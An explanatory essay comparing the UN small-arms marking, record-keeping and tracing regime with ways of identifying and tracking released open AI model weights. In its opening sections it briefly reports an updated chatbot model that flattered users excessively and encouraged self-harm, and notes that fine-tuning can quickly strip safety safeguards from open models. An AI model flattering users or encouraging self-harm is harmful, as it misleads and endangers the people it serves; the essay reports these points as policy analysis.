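# Small-arms marking and tracing as a model for tracking released AI model weights

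## Why compare AI model weights with small arms?

Small arms are weapons that one person can carry, such as pistols, rifles and submachine guns. Here the term also covers light weapons, such as mortars and heavy machine guns, which a small crew carries. Governments have agreed to mark these weapons, keep records of them, trace those held illegally and license their sale across borders, but have never agreed to eliminate them.

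Open-weight AI models pose a similar problem. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the file of learned numbers that determines what the model does, and anyone can then download, run and modify it. Some people who do so have harmful purposes, though most presumably don't, and the files are already all over the world. Guns are also widespread and mostly in private hands, so the methods that governments use on them might be useful for models too.

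### What weights are, and why nobody can recall them

The model behind a chatbot is a very long calculation. It turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A program sets them during training by comparing the model's predictions with real text and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the next prediction, over trillions of words. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned, which is why the file that stores them is so valuable.

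Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 5.6 terabytes and fits on one large hard drive. Training such a model takes a data centre, but anyone who has the file can copy it over a network connection, given enough time, and a copy of a copy works as well as the original. The largest open models need specialised hardware to run, though others are small enough for a personal device. Moonshot has a commercial reason to give the file away, since publication could spread K3 far beyond the company's own computers and help it compete with American systems.

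A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that ran only on computers the company controlled. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file but could not have withdrawn the copies people already had. Stopping downloads still slows the spread, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out.

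"Open-weight" also implies less disclosure than "open-source." Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the recipe for its training data. Someone who holds the weights therefore has the finished model but usually only a partial account of how it was made.

### What a derivative model keeps of its parent

Users change the models they download, and many publish the results. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by 2025 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models, and that making derivatives was a growing share of the activity there. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that changing a model typically takes much less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch. How much of the original model survives depends on the method used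 to change it, which matters to anyone who later wants to recognise it.

Fine-tuning continues training from the published weights, adjusting them to fit new data such as legal documents or text in a language that the developer neglected. If W is the list of original weights, the fine-tuned model has weights W + d, where d is a list of mostly small changes, so the model keeps nearly everything in its parent. Its behaviour can still change a lot. The AI Security Institute's researchers write that it takes only minutes and a few dozen training examples to undo the safeguards that developers train into open models, and Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

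Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. A weight of 0.4137 might become 0.41 or, in a coarser format, the nearest of sixteen permitted values. The file shrinks to perhaps a half or a quarter of its size, and the model usually gets a little worse. Gomes stresses that people now use free tools to run quantized models on consumer hardware, where no cloud provider can observe them.

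Merging combines two or more models into one, in the simplest case by averaging their weights position by position. Suppose that two people have each fine-tuned the same parent, which gives W + d₁ and W + d₂. The average is

W + (d₁ + d₂)/2.

Averaging the weights of two models with a common parent preserves the parent's weights in full but halves the changes each person made to them. Plain averaging of models without a common parent usually produces nonsense, so people mostly merge related models. A merged model has more than one immediate parent, so its lineage, meaning all the models it descends from, forms a web.

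In distillation, a developer puts a large number of questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, on the answers, without copying any weights. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* defines it as using one model's outputs to replicate that model's capabilities. The student can have a different size and internal design, and the teacher can be a closed model whose weights never left the company. The student picks up the teacher's behaviour, including its knowledge, style and sometimes its characteristic mistakes. An investigator who compared the two models' weights number by number would have no reason to expect a match.

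The other three operations leave detectable traces. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that researchers have reconstructed a genealogy of models from the weights alone, without using the uploaders' descriptions. Even a correct genealogy may be incomplete. Cisco's *Models Don’t Have Passports* (2026) uses the term "provenance entanglement" for models that take their base weights from one organisation, their distillation teacher from another and their synthetic training data from a third, sometimes in different countries. These models have several origins, unlike a rifle, which has a maker and a country of manufacture.

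### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models are months behind the best closed ones. If they were many years behind, tracking them would be a low priority. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open model's score on a common capability index and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

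These lags grow by a day each day until somebody publishes a stronger open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. But the range has been fairly stable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. In cybersecurity, where the worry about misuse is most immediate, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the top open model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that the AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months in July. Mozilla, which used the length of the tasks that models can complete, estimated about 4.4 months. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached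 the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap larger than any of these numbers. Still, a capability that first appears in a closed product will probably be available for download within a year, often much sooner, and after that it stays available.

### A billion guns

The Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, estimates that there were more than one billion firearms in the world in 2017. No later global estimate seems to exist. The institute's *Global Firearms Holdings* estimates that civilians held 857 million of them, militaries 133 million and law enforcement agencies 23 million. Civilians in the United States held about four in ten of the total, according to its press release *More than one billion firearms in the world*.

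The civilian figure for 2006 was 650 million. It rose by 207 million over the next eleven years, or nearly 19 million a year, although the data are rough and part of the rise could come from better counting. The institute had registration figures for 133 of 230 countries and territories and relied on surveys and other sources for much of the rest, because many owners conceal their guns. Small Arms Survey's *Monitoring Civilian Firearms in Borderlands* describes the circulation of civilian guns in border regions as still hard to monitor and quantify.

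Guns also last for many decades if they are kept clean and dry. The UN's 2005 agreement on tracing allows for this by ruling that no weapon made after 1899 can count as an antique, so it still covers a rifle from the First World War. Model weights last even longer because a file does not wear out, but they lose importance faster because people move on to stronger models.

Governments regulate small arms instead of trying to eliminate them partly because they want guns for their own soldiers and police. Many also accept hunting, sport shooting and self-defence as lawful reasons for citizens to own guns, though they disagree widely about how far that acceptance should go. International agreements therefore leave domestic ownership mostly to each country and concentrate on the illicit trade. Collecting every gun would also be impractical, because there are about a billion of them and no complete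 list of where they are. Individual countries do ban some kinds of gun and destroy surplus stocks, but they can't do this for their neighbours.

Much of this also applies to open models. They have many legitimate users, including governments, and, as Gomes notes, restrictions by one jurisdiction are unlikely to contain them because weights are so easy to copy across borders.

### Earlier comparisons

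Writers on AI governance have more often looked to nuclear and other strategic weapons than to small arms. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five international security agreements, starting with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Gomes also proposes an institution with a similar role. This approach makes sense for the training of new frontier models, which needs scarce chips and a few very large, conspicuous buildings, but it is much less useful once the finished weights are on thousands of private computers.

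Existing comparisons between AI models and guns are brief and tend to serve an argument for or against restriction. *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?* (Lee, 2025) contrasts models with firearms, "which can be physically tracked, licensed, and revoked", and calls for mandatory fingerprints that trace models back to their developers. This contrast overstates how well guns are controlled, since many of the world's guns are on no register. *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, from the gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense, uses the comparison to argue that dangerous technology, including both guns and AI, should be in many hands. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) draws on the gun debate only to point out that governments have banned guns even though criminals will evade a ban, which MacCarthy believes has greatly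 benefited public safety.

None of the three examines how guns are actually marked and traced, and no published work seems to compare open weights with the UN system for doing so. The comparison here is therefore new, and readers should treat it with caution.

### Identify, record, license

Under the UN agreements and the Arms Trade Treaty, small-arms control has three basic tasks: identifying each weapon, normally by a serial number; keeping a record of where it has been; and requiring a government to approve its transfer to a new country beforehand. The sections below examine how well each task works for guns and then whether it could work for model weights.

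To identify a model, a developer can add a watermark, which is a deliberate signal, or an investigator can look for a fingerprint, which is a feature the model already has and shares with its relatives. A determined person can defeat either method. The UK AI Security Institute accepts this but still considers such methods potentially useful, "much like fingerprinting in criminal forensics". The analogy works up to a point. Any burglar can wear gloves, but plenty are careless or in a hurry, so the police still solve burglaries with fingerprints. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that the methods are informative in many cases even though people can circumvent them. Neither source gives a success rate, so "many" could mean most cases or a modest minority.

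A serial number identifies one rifle, but every copy of a published weights file is identical. A mark in the file can therefore show which model it is but not whose copy it is, and better marking techniques cannot change that. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) argues that knowing which model was involved in an incident can inform the response, particularly for open models, which circulate on sites ranging from Hugging Face to dark-web forums.

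Someone has to keep the records, and the AI Security Institute expects this to be the main obstacle. Its researchers see integrating identification methods into the platforms that distribute models as a bigger barrier than the methods themselves.

Licensing looks like the hardest small-arms control to apply to model weights, because a developer that has published its weights can no longer withhold them, whereas an arms maker that fails to get an export licence still has the rifles in its warehouse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, therefore looks for chokepoints elsewhere. MacCarthy names two candidates, the websites that host the files and the cloud companies that rent out the computers to run them, both of which American law can reach when they are in the United States.

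## What have governments agreed about marking and recording small arms?

Governments have made three global agreements on marking small arms and keeping records of them. The UN General Assembly adopted the Firearms Protocol in May 2001, and it legally binds the countries that join it. The Programme of Action, from July 2001, and the International Tracing Instrument, from December 2005, are political agreements that cover every UN member state but are not legally binding. A fourth agreement, the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, is mainly about sales and other transfers between countries.

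The Programme of Action is the broadest and vaguest of these agreements. It came out of a UN conference in New York, where governments promised to act against the illicit trade at every stage, from manufacture and brokering to the storage and destruction of surplus weapons. The Small Arms Survey (2002) found the Programme's treatment of these issues "frequently non-committal", and the Programme doesn't define small arms. Many governments at the conference wanted to negotiate a binding tracing treaty, but the conference only recommended that the UN study whether any tracing agreement was feasible. The experts who did the study reported in 2003 that it was, and the Instrument followed two years later. The Programme also set a schedule that governments still follow. They meet every two years, either for a biennial meeting or for a larger review conference, as the United Nations' *Thematic discussion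 papers submitted by the Chair* (2011) explain.

### What the mark must contain, and where it goes

The detailed rules are in the United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005). Under paragraph 8(a), states will require every maker to put a unique mark on each weapon at the time of manufacture, giving the maker's name, the country of manufacture and a serial number. All three are necessary because two factories can easily use the same serial number. States should also encourage makers to add the year, the model and the calibre. The marks on the rifle that the Warren Commission identified as the one used to shoot President Kennedy included "MADE ITALY", the calibre 6.5, the year 1940 and the serial number C2766.

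Each country chooses its own method of marking, but paragraph 7 sets standards for the result. The mark has to be on an exposed surface, readable without tools, durable and, as far as technically possible, recoverable if somebody removes it. These standards can conflict. According to guidance cards from the Small Arms Survey, stamping is cheap and gives the best chance of recovering a removed mark, but it doesn't work well on plastic. Laser engraving works well on plastic, but it costs more, and nobody can recover the mark once it has been removed.

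Under paragraph 10, the mark should go on a component whose destruction would put the weapon permanently out of use, such as the frame or receiver, the body to which the other parts attach. A serial number on a replaceable part, such as the barrel, would be lost when that part was replaced. Governments have still not settled which components count as essential, structural or controlling. At their review conference in June 2024, nearly nineteen years after they had agreed to mark these components, they resolved to "work towards a shared understanding" of which ones qualify, according to the conference report from the United Nations (2024).

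Paragraph 8(b) deals with import marks, which show the country that imported a weapon and, where possible, the year. Suppose a factory sold a rifle to one country in 1985, and that country sold it to another in 2010. Without an import mark, investigators have to start at the factory and follow the sales forward, and one missing record can end the search. An import mark from 2010 lets them start with the second country. The Firearms Protocol makes import marks mandatory, but under the Instrument states need only require them "to the extent possible".

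During the negotiations, many governments worried about the cost of marking imports, according to the Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots*. Glenn McDonald, who wrote it and had advised the chairman of the talks, still considers the weak rule on import marks one of the Instrument's main failings.

The rules for governments' own weapons are looser still. Paragraph 8(d) commits states to ensuring that the guns their armies and police already hold are "duly marked", but doesn't require the full set of maker, country and serial number. This is a serious gap, because leakage from government stocks is a major source of weapons for war zones. Under paragraph 8(c), a government that sells an inadequately marked gun to civilians must add a mark identifying itself as the source. If police seize an illicit gun, paragraph 9 requires the state either to mark and record it or to destroy it.

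### Records and requests

A serial number helps trace a gun only if someone has recorded where the gun went. Paragraph 11 commits states to keep accurate and comprehensive records of all marked weapons on their territory, again by whatever method they prefer. Paragraph 12 sets a minimum retention period of 30 years for manufacturing records and 20 years for all others, including import and export records. Paragraph 13 requires gun companies that close to hand their records to the state.

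Delegations chose these periods because they thought the ten years in the Firearms Protocol were too short for weapons that last for decades. Many wanted records kept forever, and the text calls for that "to the extent possible", but it firmly commits states only to the fixed periods. For an export record made in December 2005, when the General Assembly adopted the Instrument, the 20-year period ended in December 2025, and the rifle it describes may well still work.

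The records stay in each country. There was virtually no support in the negotiations for a new international institution, not even a small clearing house, so a state that finds a gun has to ask other states about it. Paragraphs 14 to 23 set out how:

- The state that finds the gun decides whether it is illicit. Paragraph 6 gives five possible grounds, one of which is that the gun lacks the proper marks.
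- It sends a request with the marks, type and calibre, the reasons for considering the gun illicit, and the intended use of the answer.
- The state that receives the request acknowledges it "within a reasonable time" and supplies all the relevant information it has.

The receiving state can't dispute the finding that the gun is illicit, which removes one easy excuse for delay, but no paragraph sets a deadline in days for its answer. Under paragraph 22, it may delay, shorten or refuse its answer to protect a criminal investigation, to comply with its confidentiality laws, or for national security. It may also refuse if the other side can't keep the information confidential. McDonald concedes that this gives "broad cover" to governments that want to avoid answering. The main safeguard is paragraph 23, which requires a refusing state to explain why, so the other side can at least judge whether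 it is acting in good faith.

Only states can make tracing requests. Where a government has collapsed, there may be no authority able to make one, but the final text gives UN peacekeeping operations no role in tracing. A country may still answer a request from peacekeepers if it wishes, and the Security Council can order it to.

### Was the clause on geometric symbols written for China?

Under an exception in paragraph 8(a), a state may keep a marking system that uses "simple geometric symbols in combination with a numeric and/or alphanumeric code" instead of the maker's name, country and serial number. All other states must be able to identify the country of manufacture from the mark, but the mark need not identify the maker.

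The exception seems to have been mainly a concession to China, although no country's name appears in it. The Instrument's negotiators took it almost word for word from Article 8 of the Firearms Protocol. During the Protocol talks, China proposed deleting the maker's name from the required marks and wanted the article to allow for regional differences in marking, according to footnotes in the United Nations' *Revised draft Protocol against the Illicit Manufacturing of and Trafficking in Firearms* (2000). The Small Arms Survey confirms that China pushed for geometric symbols, especially to identify manufacturers, and that many countries were extremely reluctant to agree.

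Boese's *UN General Assembly Adopts Illicit Firearms Protocol* attributes the resistance to China "and others" that do not use the Roman alphabet and did not want to give up their established marks. The United States feared that several marking systems would complicate tracing and prosecutions, but eventually accepted them. China, supported by Egypt and Pakistan, also wanted to exempt guns made solely for a country's own army or security forces, but the final Protocol has no such exemption.

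The other side did obtain a limit. States may "maintain" a symbol system, which the negotiators understood to allow such systems only in countries that already used them.

The concession makes investigators' work harder. If every gun had its maker's name in letters, police could go straight to the factory, but with a symbol they may first need help from the government that knows what it means. Most countries that use symbols reduce this problem by giving the key to Interpol, the international police organisation. Investigators would similarly depend on an AI developer if only the developer could read its model's watermark.

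The dispute also affected import marks. Some delegations thought these unnecessary as long as every gun left the factory with a mark anyone could read, but many of them would have considered import marks necessary otherwise.

China took more than twenty years to join the treaty it had helped to shape. Its legislature decided to ratify the treaty on October 24, 2023 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The NPC Standing Committee Ratified the UN Firearms Protocol*, 2023), and China ratified it on December 19, according to a paper from the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2025). The strength of China's objections in 2000 suggests that it might not have joined without the clause on symbols, though this is hard to know.

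### Why the Instrument is not a treaty

Most of the governments that spoke on the question wanted the Instrument to be legally binding. They included the European Union and ten associated states, the countries of Latin America and the Caribbean, and those of sub-Saharan Africa. The United States opposed a treaty from the first session in June 2004 and never changed its position. Egypt, Israel and Japan also preferred a political text at various times, but less firmly. The working group decided by consensus, so one determined opponent was enough to block a treaty.

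Opponents of a treaty pointed out that it would bind only the countries that ratified it and that ratification takes years, whereas a political agreement would apply immediately to every UN member, including every country that makes guns. They also predicted that governments would promise less if the promises were binding. Supporters replied that a treaty would carry more weight and that some governments needed a legal obligation to change their own laws. McDonald, who attended the talks, doubts that these arguments changed many minds.

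The group had six weeks to negotiate, but on the last afternoon, June 17, 2005, it had still not agreed on much of the text. Late that evening, the supporters of a treaty gave in to save what they had gained on marking and tracing and to preserve the practice of deciding by consensus.

The other big dispute was whether to include ammunition, with the United States and the European Union again on opposite sides. Opponents pointed out that the General Assembly's mandate for the talks did not mention ammunition. Supporters answered that the mandate covered it implicitly, because a UN panel had counted ammunition as part of "small arms and light weapons" in 1997. Germany "pleaded strongly" for including it, according to a foreword in a training module from BICC, a German research centre.

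Marking ammunition also raises technical problems that marking guns does not. The experts who prepared the talks had offered no guidance on these problems, which made it harder to put anything useful in the text. The group left ammunition out and recommended a separate UN process for it. States now have a Global Framework for managing ammunition throughout its life. They were still working out how to put it into effect in 2025, according to the notice of a *(5th Meeting) Preparatory Meeting of States on the Global Framework* (2025), ahead of a meeting planned for 2027.

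### What a binding treaty looks like

The Firearms Protocol offers a rough test of the arguments about treaties, because it covers much of the same ground in binding form.

| | Firearms Protocol | International Tracing Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Treaty | Political agreement |
| States covered | 123 parties in June 2024 | All UN members |
| Weapons covered | Barrelled firearms that one person can carry | Also most weapons for a small crew, and launchers without a barrel |
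| Transfers between governments | Exempt | No general exemption |
| Import marks | Mandatory | "To the extent possible" |
| Minimum time for records | 10 years | 30 years for manufacture, 20 for the rest |
| Removal of marks | States must make it a crime | States encourage makers to prevent it |

The opponents of a treaty were partly right. The binding Protocol covers fewer weapons than the other instrument, exempts sales between governments and requires records for a shorter time. Colombia argued strongly against the exemption because guns sold between governments can also end up on the illicit market, but most delegations considered such sales too close to national security. However, the Protocol is stricter about import marks, and only the Protocol requires states to make removing marks a crime.

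The Protocol also spread slowly. It needed forty ratifications to come into force, which it did only in July 2005, four years after its adoption. UNODC (2024), the UN office responsible for the treaty, counts 123 parties, including China, and describes the growth as slow but steady. That total equals just under two thirds of the UN's membership.

The National Rifle Association and an international federation of sport-shooting groups also took part in the Protocol talks. They opposed further restrictions on ownership and kept rules on domestic possession out of the treaty, but they did not obstruct marking. The Protocol therefore requires a mark on the gun but no national register of owners, so the trail may stop soon after the gun crosses a border.

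### What states disclose about compliance

Governments mostly report on themselves. Paragraph 36 commits each state to report every two years on how it is carrying out the Instrument. McDonald counted this as an important advance because reporting under the Programme of Action had been optional. Governments have since softened the commitment. In the outcome of the 2024 review conference, they refer to "voluntary national reports" and resolve to "voluntarily report on a biennial basis". Neither the Instrument nor the Programme provides for inspectors to check the reports.

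Shortly before the General Assembly adopted the Instrument in 2005, researchers asked 37 countries in the Americas, Europe and southern Africa how they were preparing for it. Thirty replied; the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Italy, Mauritius, Spain and the United States did not. Some countries said only that they complied, while others admitted that they had not checked whether their laws were adequate. Only a handful acknowledged that they would have to change anything. Many had not chosen an office to receive tracing requests, so other countries would not know whom to ask. The survey is two decades old and measured readiness rather than results, so it is weak evidence about compliance today, but it does show that a government may say it complies without having done much.

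China's account is similarly hard to assess. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs has told other governments that China took an active part in negotiating the Instrument and has issued detailed new rules on marking. This is more specific than a bare claim of compliance, but it doesn't show whether factories follow the rules. *The International Tracing Instrument*, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), concludes that persistent problems, including with identification and marking, have kept the agreement from working fully.

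### The meeting of June 2026

Roughly 140 countries attended the Ninth Biennial Meeting in New York on June 1–5, 2026, according to *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States*, written by an observer from Pax Christi International, the Catholic peace movement. The observer found the mood mostly constructive until the last afternoon, when the chair announced that there was still no final document to circulate because a very small number of delegations objected. The United Nations (2026) published an automatic transcript of what followed.

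After a break for negotiations, the secretariat read out some final changes to the draft. One made the promised measures "subject to the respective constitutional and legal systems of states". The 2024 declaration already contained that phrase, which leaves each government a good deal of discretion in how it applies the measures.

The United States then asked for separate votes on three paragraphs. It wanted the text on assistance to put more responsibility on the countries receiving it. It also objected to a paragraph that might support considering anything other than merit in hiring or promotion, and to wording that could imply a commitment to transfer technology. Iran asked for votes on two paragraphs that mention the maritime side of the arms trade, because it believed they extended the agreements beyond what states had accepted. It also complained that the draft did not adequately reaffirm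 that the measures were voluntary, and did not adequately address sanctions, which it called "unilateral coercive measures".

Belgium, South Africa, Ghana, Colombia and Nigeria wanted to decide on the document as a whole. The meeting rejected separate votes by 94 to 3, with 24 abstentions, and then adopted the whole document by 128 to 1, with 1 abstention. The chair announced the totals without naming the countries.

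The United States protested that the chair had misread the rules and that earlier meetings had allowed votes on single paragraphs. It then dissociated itself from at least a dozen paragraphs, including some on gender, technology transfer and the UN's regional disarmament centres. Iran dissociated itself from the two maritime paragraphs.

Pax Christi International regards these disputes as not directly related to the trade in small arms. This is fair for most of the American objections, none of which concerned marks or records. It is less fair for Iran, which reserves the right not to carry out the measures by insisting they are voluntary. The vote of 128 to 1 still showed overwhelming support, but governments had adopted the 2024 outcome by consensus, and a political agreement has little to rely on except that everybody accepted it.

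A new technical expert group, open to all states, held its first meeting the same week, on June 4 and 5, led by Michael Imran Kanu, Sierra Leone's ambassador to the UN. The 2024 review conference had created the group to recommend how to respond, under the two agreements, to changes in how guns are designed and made, particularly plastic guns, modular guns with interchangeable parts, and 3D-printed guns. The group made no recommendations at this meeting. Kanu's summary of the discussion, issued on his own responsibility, mentions artificial intelligence only as a tool for detecting weapons, such as those sent by post.

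The group will meet again during the Tenth Biennial Meeting in 2028, and governments are to consider its recommendations then or, at the latest, at the 2030 review conference. Kanu warns in the summary that methods of making and trafficking guns are changing too fast for this timetable. The group's recommendations require consensus, so Iran or the United States could block them in 2028 even if every other country agreed.

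## How is a weapon traced, and does tracing work?

Tracing a gun means following its records from the factory, or from the last known import, to the point where it became illegal. Investigators call this the point of diversion. *SDG indicator metadata* (2024), from UNODC and the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes it as the time, place and circumstances in which a weapon "left the licit circuit and entered the illicit one". Investigators find this point for only a minority of the guns police seize. The best evidence that tracing reduces the supply of guns to criminals comes from one shop near Milwaukee, and it is more about publishing trace data than about tracing itself.

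### Following one rifle

Suppose that police in country A find a military rifle in a smuggler's van in 2026 and don't know its history. The case is hypothetical, but its steps are typical. A factory in country B made the rifle in 1991, and B exported it to country C in 1992. C sold it to the army of country D in 2008, and a soldier stole it from a barracks in D in 2015.

The police first identify the rifle by photographing it and recording its maker, model, calibre, serial number and any import marks. This is easy to get wrong because many countries have made Kalashnikov-type rifles that look nearly the same, and an officer who has never handled one may copy down a model number instead of the serial number. If the police name the wrong country of manufacture, they will write to a government that has no record of the rifle, and its reply will make the rifle seem untraceable.

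Some guns also carry a false maker's name. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation whose teams examine and trace weapons recovered in war zones, regularly finds such counterfeits. When it asked the Turkish company Girsan about two pistols with Girsan markings, the company replied that it had made only one. Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing* puts counterfeits at around 2% of the weapons the organisation traces, with a much higher share in West Africa and Afghanistan.

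The police then search their own country's records. If a licensed owner in A had reported the rifle stolen, the trace would take an afternoon. UNODC's *Firearms Trafficking* (2022) counts such a search as tracing, so official figures on successful traces include many cases in which nobody contacted another country. The rifle from the van isn't in any of A's registers.

A therefore has to ask abroad, starting with B because the rifle has no import mark. According to the Small Arms Survey (2009), investigators usually approach the countries of manufacture and import, and sometimes the companies directly, then follow the records forward in time. B finds its export record from 1992 and names C as the buyer. B has kept this record for 34 years, although the International Tracing Instrument would have let B destroy it after 20. C finds a record of selling the rifle to D in 2008. D's army finds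 the rifle in its March 2014 inventory but not in the next one, from 2017.

The entry from March 2014 is the last legal record, the last recorded information about the gun's status and lawful holder. The theft must have happened between the two inventories, and D can now ask who had the keys to the armoury in those years. If D's army had last counted its rifles in 2009, the same trace would have left a 17-year gap and been of little use. UNODC and UNODA would count both traces as successes, because in their statistics they treat finding the last legal record abroad as finding the point of diversion.

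Guns are also diverted in ways other than theft from a barracks. Officials sell them from government stocks, rebels capture them, and buyers forge end-user certificates, the documents in which an importer states who will use the weapons. *Measuring the Scope and Scale of Illicit Arms Trafficking* (Vázquez del Mercado, Scaturro and Goodwin, 2025) reports that the South African police lost about 30,000 guns to theft and other causes between 2003 and 2023. Marsh (2024) defines diversion more broadly in *Illicit Firearms Trafficking*, including cases where somebody stops using a gun in the way the authorities permitted, even if it never changes hands. A gun from an illegal workshop was never lawful, so UNODC and UNODA treat its manufacture as the point of diversion.

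### iARMS and eTrace

Two computer systems make these requests easier. INTERPOL runs iARMS, the Illicit Arms Records and tracing Management System, for the police of its member countries. Police enter records of lost, stolen or trafficked guns, and police elsewhere can check a seized gun against these records. They can also use iARMS to send trace requests and receive replies in a standard form.

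iARMS does not contain countries' full gun registers. The police in A would have got a match for the rifle only if D's army had noticed the theft and D's police had entered it. A search that finds nothing therefore says little about whether a gun is legal, and an army that conceals its losses will keep its guns out of the database.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that regulates gun dealers, runs the American tracing system, eTrace. Police in the United States, and in foreign countries that have an agreement with ATF, submit a gun's details online. ATF staff then contact the maker or importer to identify the wholesaler, the wholesaler to identify the dealer, and the dealer to identify the buyer from a form it keeps. They need this chain because American law forbids a general federal register of gun owners. When a dealer closes, its forms go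 to ATF, which stores them as images that staff cannot search by name.

An eTrace result normally ends with the gun's first retail buyer, since most private resales leave no federal record. That buyer may have bought the gun for a criminal or sold it lawfully ten years before the crime. ATF therefore also reports the "time to crime", the interval between that first sale and the gun's recovery by police. Finding a gun at a crime scene two months after the sale suggests that somebody bought it to use in a crime, but this inference is very weak after fifteen years.

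In its national assessment of gun commerce and trafficking, ATF reported that it had identified a buyer for roughly three-quarters of the crime guns that police submitted between 2017 and 2021. In 2021, according to Vázquez del Mercado and colleagues, it traced 361,587 guns to the state they came from, most often Texas, Florida or Georgia.

The foreign results are lower and mean something different:

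| Country where police recovered the gun | Share traced to the United States | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 86–93% | 2016–2021 |
| Mexico | about 68% | 2016–2021 |
| Honduras | 58% | 2021 |
| Panama | 58% | 2021 |
| El Salvador | 53% | 2021 |
| Guatemala | 37% | 2021 |

Such numbers cover only the guns that foreign police ask ATF to trace, and police have more reason to ask about a gun with American markings. People often read the numbers as the American share of all illegal guns in a country, but in Mexico, for example, that share could be well below 68%.

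### How many traces succeed?

The usual global figure is that authorities established the illicit origin of 28% of the guns seized, found or surrendered from 2016 to 2020. It comes from the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2022* (2022), which used data from 20 countries. The UN collects this data to track progress on one of its Sustainable Development Goals targets, to significantly reduce illicit arms flows by 2030.

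Vázquez del Mercado and colleagues give the same 28% but attribute it to 14 countries, citing a 2020 UNODC study whose data end in 2017. The correct number of countries for the period up to 2020 is 20. The UN Secretary-General's 2022 progress report also includes the 28% figure, but not the number of countries.

UNODC and UNODA calculate the percentage for each country from seven groups of guns:

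share = (A + B + C) / (A + B + C + D + E + F + G)

A is the number of guns that the police found in a national register, for example listed as stolen. B is the number they traced through a foreign register, and C is the number whose origin they established in another way, such as through an informant. The other four groups count as failures. In D the police tried to trace the gun but learned too little, in E the trace is still running, in F nobody tried, and in G nobody recorded whether the gun had a unique mark.

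The 28% is a share of all marked guns seized, including those nobody tried to trace, so it is not the success rate of attempted traces. Suppose that a country seizes 100 marked guns, tries to trace 60 of them, and establishes the origin of 28. The UN's share is 28%, but the police succeeded in 47% of their attempts. The share for recent years may also be too low because traces that take several requests may still be open when the country reports.

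Other features of the calculation make tracing look better than it is. The formula leaves out guns known to have no unique mark. The UN Statistics Division estimates from 55 states' data that about 83% of seized guns are potentially traceable. If 28% of these lead to an origin, the share for all seized guns is about 0.83 × 0.28, or 23%, though the two percentages come from different groups of countries. Of the 28 percentage points, 16 were domestic successes and only 11 involved a foreign register. In a separate set of 18 countries in 2018 and 2019, police traced 9% of all seized guns internationally. The Instrument is meant for international tracing, so 9% is arguably the best single measure of how well it works.

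Averaging may also make the tracing rate look higher than it is. The Secretary-General's report says that countries traced 28% "on average", which suggests an average of national rates. Countries that seize more than 10,000 guns a year, mostly in Latin America and the Caribbean, all fall below 28%. If the UN averaged national rates, the share of all guns traced in the 20 countries would be lower than 28%, perhaps by a lot. For example, if one country seizes 100 guns and traces half of them, while another seizes 20,000 and traces a tenth, the average of their rates is 30%, but together they have traced 2,050 of 20,100 guns, or about 10%.

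The bigger problem is missing data. Between 2018 and 2023, 115 states answered UNODC's questionnaire at least once, but only 29 supplied the data needed for the calculation. Police forces that can count their traces are probably also better than most at tracing. A few countries can also change the result substantially. UNODA attributes a high success rate in the national reports for 2024 mainly to Jamaica and Burkina Faso. The UN's series now runs to 2024, according to Our World in Data's *Share of small arms and light weapons with illicit origin* (2026), so the 28% is best treated as a rough figure for the late 2010s.

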